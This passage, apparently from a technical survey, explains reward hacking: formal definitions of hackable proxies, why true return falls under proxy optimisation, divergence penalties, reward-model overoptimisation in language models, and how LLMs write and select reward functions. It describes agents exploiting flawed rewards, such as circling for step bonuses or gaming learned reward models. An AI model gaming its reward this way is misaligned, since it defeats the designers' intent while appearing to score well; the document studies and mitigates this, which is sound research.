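The researchers also tried to detect harmful policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector had at least one task on which it gave a harmful policy a higher suspicion score than a harmless one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

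The researchers made every proxy wrong on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The sudden drops are the more useful finding, because a designer who extrapolates from tests of a few small agents would miss them.

### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

A stricter approach is to look for proxies that cannot mislead any optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the standard definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

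J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two earns more true reward.

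If policies can be random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans another room has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0, which is lower, but a true return of 1, which is higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost always so. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It also assumes that the policy set contains an open set, meaning that for some policy in it, the set also includes every policy with slightly different action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, then at least one of these statements is true:

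- One of the rewards gives every policy in the set the same return.
- The two rewards put all the policies in the set in the same order.

The paper's abstract includes only the constant case, but the theorem also covers rewards that order policies the same way. For example, doubling a reward leaves the order of policies unchanged, as does potential-based shaping under the conditions described earlier.

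The assumption holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only policies with a high proxy return therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

The reason is easiest to see with visit frequencies. For a policy π, let η(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ per step. If R(s, a) is the reward for that action, the return is

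J(π) = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a)

where the sum covers every state and action. Each reward therefore rises steadily in one direction through the space of visit frequencies. If two rewards rise in different directions, some small step goes up under one and down under the other. An open set leaves room to take that step.

Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that unhackable pairs beyond the two exceptions always exist for finite sets of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any two rewards that each rank one policy above the other must put them in either the same order or opposite orders. The paper also extends the theory to learned simulators and shows that, on large policy sets, an imperfect simulator will almost always reverse the order of some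 policies too.

The theorem does not show that training will find a reversal, or that a reversal will do much harm. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. The pair is hackable because cleaning only the attic with probability 0.995, and otherwise cleaning nothing, has a higher proxy return than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.995 against 0.99) but a lower true return (0.995 against 1). However, any reversal lowers the true return by less than 0.01, and cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards.

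Some reward errors help an agent learn. The plain bonuses for the key and the door are hackable relative to the sparse reward, because an agent that only opens the door can score higher than one that reaches the goal slowly. But bonuses of this kind let PPO learn the task on the 8×8 grid. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict.

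### Why the true return turns downwards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used the same geometry to explain why the true return can rise before it falls. Each policy is a point in the space of visit frequencies. Together these points form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between two rewards measures how differently they rank policies. At an angle of zero, the rankings are identical.

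For example, a robot might mop, dust or wait at each step. The true reward is 1 for mopping, 3 for dusting and 0 for waiting, while the proxy reward is 3, 2 and 0. The shares of time the robot spends on the three actions add up to 1, so together they define a point in a triangle whose corners represent always mopping, always dusting and always waiting.

Suppose a robot starts by choosing at random, then changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Subtracting the average proxy reward, 5/3, from each of the three rewards gives that direction, which is 4/3 for mopping, 1/3 for dusting and −5/3 for waiting. Of the time the robot takes from waiting, four fifths therefore goes to mopping and one fifth to dusting. The true return also rises, because any work is better than waiting.

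Eventually the robot has no waiting time left, and the path reaches the edge of the triangle. The robot can then raise its proxy return only by shifting time from dusting to mopping. Each hundredth of its time that it shifts adds 0.01 to the proxy return per step and subtracts 0.02 from the true return.

| Point on the path | Mopping | Dusting | Waiting | Proxy return per step | True return per step |
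|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Best proxy policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

More generally, if the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees, the true return rises until the path meets a boundary. The boundary blocks part of the proxy's direction, so the path bends. Its new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true return falls. In this example, the two rewards are 60 degrees apart. If the proxy instead gave 2 for mopping and 3 for dusting, they would be only 22 degrees apart. The path would then turn towards dusting at the boundary, and the true return would keep rising to 3.

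In larger tasks, the path can hit many boundaries, and each turn brings a new risk that true performance will start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy return rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn. Their account assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route, which they expect of most algorithms but did not prove.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the true return, using generated grid worlds, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, the paper drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. It then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation for each proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

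That figure counts any drop, however small. It also depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and real designers don't make errors at random. The experiments computed policies directly, without neural networks, so poor exploration or a bad critic could not have caused the drops.

### Stopping early

The slowing rise of the proxy return gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that training should stop before the first step for which

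(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

where the distance is measured in visit frequencies. Below this rate, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall, and the designer can't rule out that it is the true one.

In the example with an angle of 60 degrees, the proxy's direction has length 2.16, so the threshold is 0.866 × 2.16 = 1.87. The proxy return rises at a rate of 2.16 before the edge and 0.71 after it. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest on this path.

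The same rule is too cautious with the better proxy. At an angle of 22 degrees the threshold is 0.80, and the proxy again rises at 0.71 along the edge, so the rule stops there too. The true return is 2.2 at that point and would have kept rising to 3, so the robot loses 27% of the best possible return by stopping.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true performance, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the kind and size of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule needs visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large tasks, and an upper limit on θ, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. If the designer sets that limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

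### Staying close to a base policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and collect the states and actions it visits. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over those states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

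This definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the base policy rarely visits. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for ordinary drivers because they hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, but it becomes a bad proxy for an agent that has learned to stop there.

Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the improvement in true return. Let T be the gain in true return over the base policy and P the gain in proxy return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

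T ≥ (1/r) × ( P − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the base policy's. The visit frequencies here are scaled to add up to 1, and the new policy must not visit anything that the base policy never visits.

The bound comes from splitting the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy can gain proxy reward from either part. The error can rise by at most √χ² on average, which adds at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

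With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the policy moves further from the base policy to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25. The true return may still have risen, but the bound no longer rules out a fall.

The bound suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty should be smaller when the correlation is higher. The usual KL penalty for language models instead compares action probabilities in each state and ignores how often the policy reaches that state.

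That difference can be large when one action has lasting effects. Suppose an agent takes an unusual turn on its first step and then acts as the base policy would for the next 99. Its action probabilities differ at only one step in a hundred, but it may spend nearly the whole episode in places where the base policy rarely goes. In the diabetes task, slightly smaller doses of insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to give a general lower bound like theirs.

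The chi-squared divergence also penalises the new policy more heavily than KL divergence does for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Over the new policy's visits, chi-squared averages the ratio of new to base visit frequencies, minus 1, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the new policy takes an action 10 times as often as the base policy, the terms are 9 for chi-squared and 2.3 for KL. If it takes the action 1,000 times as often, they are 999 and 6.9.

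Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on three tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a learned reward. In the diabetes task, they swapped the two goals, making health the true reward and saving money the proxy. They estimated the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies using a network trained to distinguish the policies' visits. The table gives the median true return over five seeds, with the traffic and diabetes returns in thousands.

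| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

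Without a penalty, every policy ended with a lower true reward than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty on visits closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. For the language model, which gives one answer to each prompt, penalties on visits and actions are equivalent, and the results with chi-squared and KL penalties differed by no more than the variation between seeds.

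Applying the penalty to visits rather than actions seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. In the diabetes task, a KL penalty on visits scored −48.9, close to the −47.6 for chi-squared and far above the −73.4 for a KL penalty on actions. The tomato task was an exception: chi-squared on visits scored 9.17 and KL on visits scored 6.86.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A designer who could measure the true reward that often would have less need for a proxy. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues left out training on the "true" reward because it was itself a learned model that could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

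### Optimising against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy they find the reward in this set that gives it the lowest return, and they train the policy to make that lowest return as high as possible. In the notation above, the worst-case gain is

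r P − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − P² )

The P² appears because part of the change in visits produced the gain in proxy reward, and only the rest can come from behaviour on which the proxy gives no guidance. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.38, compared with 0.33 from the earlier bound.

A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This excludes many implausible rewards and shows which weights would hurt the policy most.

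Liu and colleagues tested their methods on the same five tasks. The methods had higher worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared method and remained competitive on the true reward. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were missing from training.

The method optimises worst-case return, so its better score on that measure is unsurprising. A broader test used 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and epidemic tasks. In this test, the general version had a higher average return and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

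Part of the improvement came from more training for the network that estimates visit ratios. The original method trained this network too little, so policies still went to places that the base policy never visited. The extra training reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return even without the new objective.

Choosing r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards, remains a problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. This selection method avoids using the true reward, but the guarantee holds only if the actual correlation is r, and a high worst-case return is not evidence that it is.

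### Curves for learned reward models

The best-known measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices between pairs of answers.

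They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

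PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, β describes how strongly that gain reverses, and both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At twice that distance, the gain would be gone. For PPO, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

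Further optimisation lowers true performance only when the proxy's errors are larger or more systematic among the answers with very high proxy scores. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 above average, and one that scores 4 above has an expected true score 2 above. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the expected true score, but only by half as much as the proxy score.

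Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger policy did not worsen overoptimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true scores at almost the same KL divergence. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, however, larger networks often reduced true performance more, so the effect of greater capability varies by setting.

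Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the true score. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the result holds, a fair test of a penalty would compare the penalised run with an unpenalised run stopped at its highest true score, not only with one trained to the end.

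*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, and that the PPO formula fits these methods too. With GPT-4's judgements as the true metric, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled in the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

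σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy cannot raise this limit and only adds the risk of exploiting errors in the proxy. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the useful KL divergence by only about 6.2 (log 500).

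To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57.1% for one based on M itself. This is strong evidence for very slow growth, but the first two results are too close to settle the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they do not show how far PPO can safely optimise a proxy.

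A program that checks answers can avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but only if it checks the right thing. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, the accuracy of the mathematics model rewarded only for format soon levelled off but did not collapse. One likely reason is that a format reward has a ceiling. Once every answer has the right format, the proxy no longer changes the policy. A learned reward model usually has no such ceiling, so training can continue to raise scores after the answers have stopped getting better.

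## How do language models write reward functions, and how is one chosen?

A language model can evaluate the agent's behaviour during training, with its evaluation serving as the reward, or it can write a program beforehand that computes the reward at every step. Most recent work uses the second method. A model can write dozens of these programs in a few minutes, so the designer has to choose one.

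### Scoring behaviour or writing code

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 judge an agent's behaviour directly. Their prompt contained a task description, the user's objective, a text version of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

In one experiment, the agent decided whether to accept a share of a sum of money on behalf of a user who would reject anything below a threshold, such as 30%. The prompt didn't mention the threshold, but GPT-3 labelled offers with high accuracy when given a single example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by 32% on average and the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 29%, so the agents largely repeated GPT-3's labelling mistakes.

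Having a language model score behaviour directly suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a "versatile" style of negotiating. But the model has to run throughout training, and a yes-or-no label for a whole episode is a sparse reward, which can be hard to learn from. Reward code runs without the model and can reward intermediate steps, and the designer can read it.

### A reward function for the key and the door

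This short invented program is typical of what a model might write:

```python
def reward_fn(info, memory):
    terms = {"goal": 0.0, "key": 0.0, "door": 0.0, "time": -0.001}
    if info["at_goal"]:
        terms["goal"] = 1.0
    if info["has_key"] and not memory["key_paid"]:
        terms["key"] = 0.2
        memory["key_paid"] = True
    if info["door_open"] and not memory["door_paid"]:
        terms["door"] = 0.3
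        memory["door_paid"] = True
    return sum(terms.values()), terms
```

The environment supplies `info`, which describes the current step. The program uses `memory`, which resets each episode, to record which bonuses it has already given.

The goal term gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal. The key and door terms add 0.2 and 0.3, and the checks on `memory` stop the agent from collecting them at every step. The time term subtracts 0.001 per step to favour shorter routes. For the agent that takes the key after ten steps, opens the door after twenty and reaches the goal after thirty, the time term lowers the return from 1.17 to about 1.14.

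The last line returns the total, which the agent trains on, and the separate terms, which help with diagnosis.

Reward code written by a language model need not take the potential-based form that preserves the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes having the model rate states from 0 to 1 and using the ratings as the potential Φ. Bad ratings could then slow learning but not change the best policy. The paper notes that Eureka and Text2Reward, the two best-known systems for writing reward code, lack this protection. Their users rely on testing the agents that each reward produces.

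### How Eureka works

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. The system gives the model a sentence or two describing the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the program can observe, with any existing reward code removed. The prompt also includes general advice, such as returning each reward term separately, but no hints about the particular task.

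GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate reward functions independently. Some contain errors and won't run, but if each had an 80% chance of failing, the chance that all 16 failed would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

The system trains one new agent with PPO on each working candidate. It then scores each agent with F, a separate task measure that the benchmark's designers supplied. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved more than 0.39 units and 0 otherwise. In each round, the system selects the candidate whose agent has the highest F, regardless of how much of the candidate's reward that agent collected.

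Next, the system sends GPT-4 the winning program and a summary of its training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists the value of every reward term, and of F, at intervals during training. Suppose that, for the program above, the key term quickly rises to 0.2 per episode while the door term and the success rate stay at zero. The separate terms show that the agent picks up the key but gets no further, whereas the success rate alone would show only that the reward had failed. The model might then add a bonus for approaching the door. The prompt also includes advice to rescale terms that are much larger than the others, and to rewrite or drop terms that never change.

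GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the reward function in each cycle, and each search runs for five cycles. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, which allows up to 400 candidates per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs because the simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel.

The feedback helped. On a standard set of nine robot tasks, sending GPT-4 only the values of F lowered the average score by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also gave better results than one round of 32.

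### The comparison with human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, 20 of which involved a pair of robot hands. They reported that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones.

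Engineers had tuned the training settings to make the human rewards work, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka had the advantage of searching over hundreds of candidates and keeping the one that scored highest on F, while the benchmark supplied only one human reward per task. The experiment used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how current models compare with experts.

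### What newer systems changed

Eureka's prompt includes only the best reward program from the latest round. If that round goes badly, the next one starts from a worse program, even though the better one is still stored. *R^2E* (2026) addresses this by keeping a permanent pool of the best rewards from all rounds. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms instead of whole programs, builds each new reward as a weighted sum of stored terms, and can undo harmful changes.

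*RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree, so that the search can return to an earlier branch. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also uses a tree, along with a record of past experiments. On three walking and crawling tasks, removing that record cut average accuracy, computed from the simulated robot's movements, from 51% to 11%. The reported variation covers only repeated tests of the selected policies, so some of the drop could reflect one lucky or unlucky search.

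Most of these changes affect how the model writes the next candidate. *RF-Agent* still includes success rates in its prompts and asks the model for a higher task score. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, replaces the single score with several measures, but people still choose those measures.

### Feedback from people watching the robot

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied less on a numerical score. The researchers gave GPT-4 a compact description of the environment as Python classes listing the robot, the objects and their properties. They also supplied useful functions and, in some experiments, reward code for the most similar task in a library. Running each generated program and sending any error messages back to the model reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

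Without human feedback, agents trained on the model's reward code did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on the experts' rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. For harder or ambiguous tasks, a user watches a video of the trained agent and describes in ordinary language what is wrong, and the model revises the code.

In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the original prompt included an example from the library. The improvement was smaller without the example. The researchers gave the comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves, not the code.

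A person watching a video can notice things that the designer forgot to measure. When Xie and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up, and one human comment fixed this. Ma and colleagues also used human comments to change how a humanoid ran. Most of 20 users preferred the resulting gait, although the robot ran more slowly and would have had a lower F. Watching 400 videos per task is impractical, so large searches need an automatic score.

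### Choosing the best of three

Suppose a model writes three reward functions for the key-and-door task, and each independently has a 58% chance of training an agent that succeeds. If the designer trains an agent on each and keeps one that passes a reliable success test, the search fails only if all three fail:

1 − 0.42³ = 0.926

The chance of getting a working reward rises from 58% to 93%, even though the model is no better at writing rewards.

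Suppose a designer without a success test keeps the reward function whose agent earns the highest return under that function. The program above gives its successful agent a return of 1.14, while the reward of 0.02 for every forward step gives its circling agent up to 2.0. The designer would therefore choose the second function, even though its agent fails. The two returns are not on a common scale, so multiplying every number in the first program by 100 would reverse the choice without changing what the agent should do.

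If a candidate's return is unrelated to success, this method is equivalent to choosing at random and works 58% of the time. If failed agents always collect higher returns than successful ones, it works only when all three candidates are good, which has a probability of 0.58³, or 20%. The same three candidates can therefore give a success rate anywhere from 20% to 93%, depending on how the designer chooses.

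Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 8×8 grid. Agents trained on a single generated reward succeeded in 58.3% of episodes on average. When the team generated three rewards, tested each for 500 episodes and trained fully on the best, the average rose to 92.3%. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, because 58.3% is an average success rate, not the share of rewards that worked. But when the researchers trained agents on five rewards with five random seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%).

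Candidates from the same model and prompt may share mistakes, which makes selection less useful. In the extreme case, the model writes only good rewards for 58% of tasks and only bad ones for the rest, so choosing the best of three works no more often than using one. Selection would also hardly help on a harder grid task where the agent also has to move a ball out of the way, because single generated rewards led to success in 0.7% of episodes.

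### The true metric as judge

In a system like Eureka, the agent never trains on the true metric, but the system uses that metric to choose which reward to keep. This selection can even make up for a misleading task description. The official text that Eureka gave GPT-4 for the DoorOpenInward task says to close an open door. But the task's score is 1 when a handle distance is greater than 0.5, which fits an open door. Whatever the text led GPT-4 to write, selection would favour the rewards that happened to produce a high score.

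The same holds when the agent is itself a language model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched for rewards for training a model to solve problems, and scored each candidate with a measure separate from the reward. One candidate gave 5 for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for a correct answer after longer reasoning. The separate score showed that the model trained on this reward answered only 3% of the problems correctly, a fault that someone reading the reward code could easily have missed.

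When F is used to choose among hundreds of candidate rewards, any flaw in it favors rewards whose agents exploit that flaw. For instance, Xie and colleagues point out that a robot can open a cabinet by the edge of the door and damage it. A score that measures only how far the door has moved can't distinguish this from using the handle, so the search may settle on either. The winner's score is also likely to be partly luck, so it is worth training with the winning reward again on new seeds, as Ma and colleagues did.

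### Can a model invent the success test?

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to design reward functions without a supplied metric. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and its goal, without source code. A language model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each and records the agent's movements.

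The model then works out step by step what good behaviour would look like and proposes a numerical measure of it. It writes one program to compute the measure and another to rank the candidates by it. It does this three times. Each pair of programs selects one candidate, and the majority decides. The model receives the winner and its scores, and writes new versions for five more rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a newer release of Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model gpt-4.1-nano for both. They then trained agents on each final reward with four new seeds and evaluated the agents on human-defined measures. The table gives the average over the ten runs and then the best run.

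| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt given the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 | 6.88 / 3.38 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 | 7.01 / 7.49 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 4.53 / 5.14 |
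| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.54 |

The best runs of LEARN-Opt and Eureka each beat the original reward on four of the five tasks. But the average run of every system was worse than the original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user should run the search many times and keep the best result.

That advice brings back the problem LEARN-Opt was meant to solve. LEARN-Opt chose candidates within each run using its own measures, but the researchers used human-defined measures to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such measures can't reliably find the best run, so the average result is a better guide to what they would get. The best results are also probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same tests to select and score them.

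The last column shows the effect of using the supplied metric in the search. For the four-legged robot, the metric raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 2.50 to 0.41. For the quadcopter, it reduced both the average distance and the variation. It made little difference to the humanoid and the cabinet, and pole balancing got worse on average. A good metric can therefore make a search much more reliable, but not if the search rarely produces a good candidate.

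### When one model writes the reward and the test

A language model that misinterprets a task may build the same error into both the reward function and the success test. For example, if it treats opening the door as the aim of the key-and-door task, it may write a function that rewards opening the door and a test that counts open doors. The agent can then get a high return and a perfect test score without reaching the goal. The test was meant to be independent of the proxy reward, but it can't detect this failure because it repeats the reward's error.

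Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently has a 20% chance of preferring a bad candidate to a good one, the majority will prefer the bad one about 10% of the time. If all three misread the same 20% of tasks in the same way, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a single judge's.

Cardenoso and Caarls checked their judges against the human-defined measures on 150 sets of candidates from three of the tasks. Agreement improved as they added judges, but hardly at all beyond three, as one would expect if the judges shared their remaining mistakes. Vaguer goals would be a harder test, because the goals in these tasks were easy to turn into measures. For example, "Run forward as fast as possible" leads almost directly to average forward speed, which a model may measure correctly even if it has trouble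 writing a reward for running.

Using different models for the two jobs may reduce the overlap. Cardenoso and Caarls tried several models, and the only set-up that found a reward better than the original for the humanoid used gpt-4.1-nano to write the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini to write the tests. This happened only once, and the reason may simply be that the larger model wrote better tests, not that the models were different. Sadikoglu and colleagues use one model to write the code, another to watch videos of the agent during the search, and a panel of three others to rate the final behaviour. But the panel gave 3.94 out of 5 to a trotting robot that scored 0% on a measure computed from its movements, so Sadikoglu and colleagues also report measurements from the simulator and human preferences.

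## Why do reward functions written by language models fail?

A generated reward function can run without errors, look sensible and still train an agent that never does the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on generated rewards in 13 environments and examined the code of the rewards that needed repair. Most of the faulty functions either rewarded the agent continuously for something other than the task or relied on a wrong interpretation of the environment's output.

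### Thirteen environments and five kinds of reward

Nine of the environments are small grid worlds, including two sizes of Door Key. A simulated arm has to reach a target in two others, and a simulated body has to run or hop forward in the last two. Every agent trained with PPO, usually with ten random seeds for each kind of reward. Training in the grid worlds lasted 3,000 episodes, and the success rate covers the last 100.

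The team compared the environment's own reward with four alternatives: a reward a language model wrote in one attempt, one the model wrote and then repaired, a hand-written one, and a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states.

Repair starts with a short test in which a new agent trains for 500 episodes on a reward function written by the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, repair stops. Otherwise the model receives its old code, the success rate, the mean reward, any automatic warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and it writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final version for the full 3,000 episodes.

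### What the faulty code did

Wang and colleagues use the term "reward flooding" for continuous rewards that outweigh the reward for finishing. The 0.02 for every forward step is their clearest example, but the fault can be subtler. Another function for the 8×8 grid gave 0.2 once for the key, 0.25 once for the door, and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key with the door still closed.

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key adds up to a discounted return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0 if the agent holds it forever. Opening the door ends that reward but gives 0.25 immediately and up to 1 at the goal. If the agent takes 28 steps to get from the door to the goal, opening the door yields at most 0.25 + 0.755, just over 1.0. If it takes 29 steps or more, it does better by keeping the door closed. A skilled agent needs far fewer steps, so the best policy still finishes the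 task, but a beginner that wanders around the second room gets more reward by standing still with the key.

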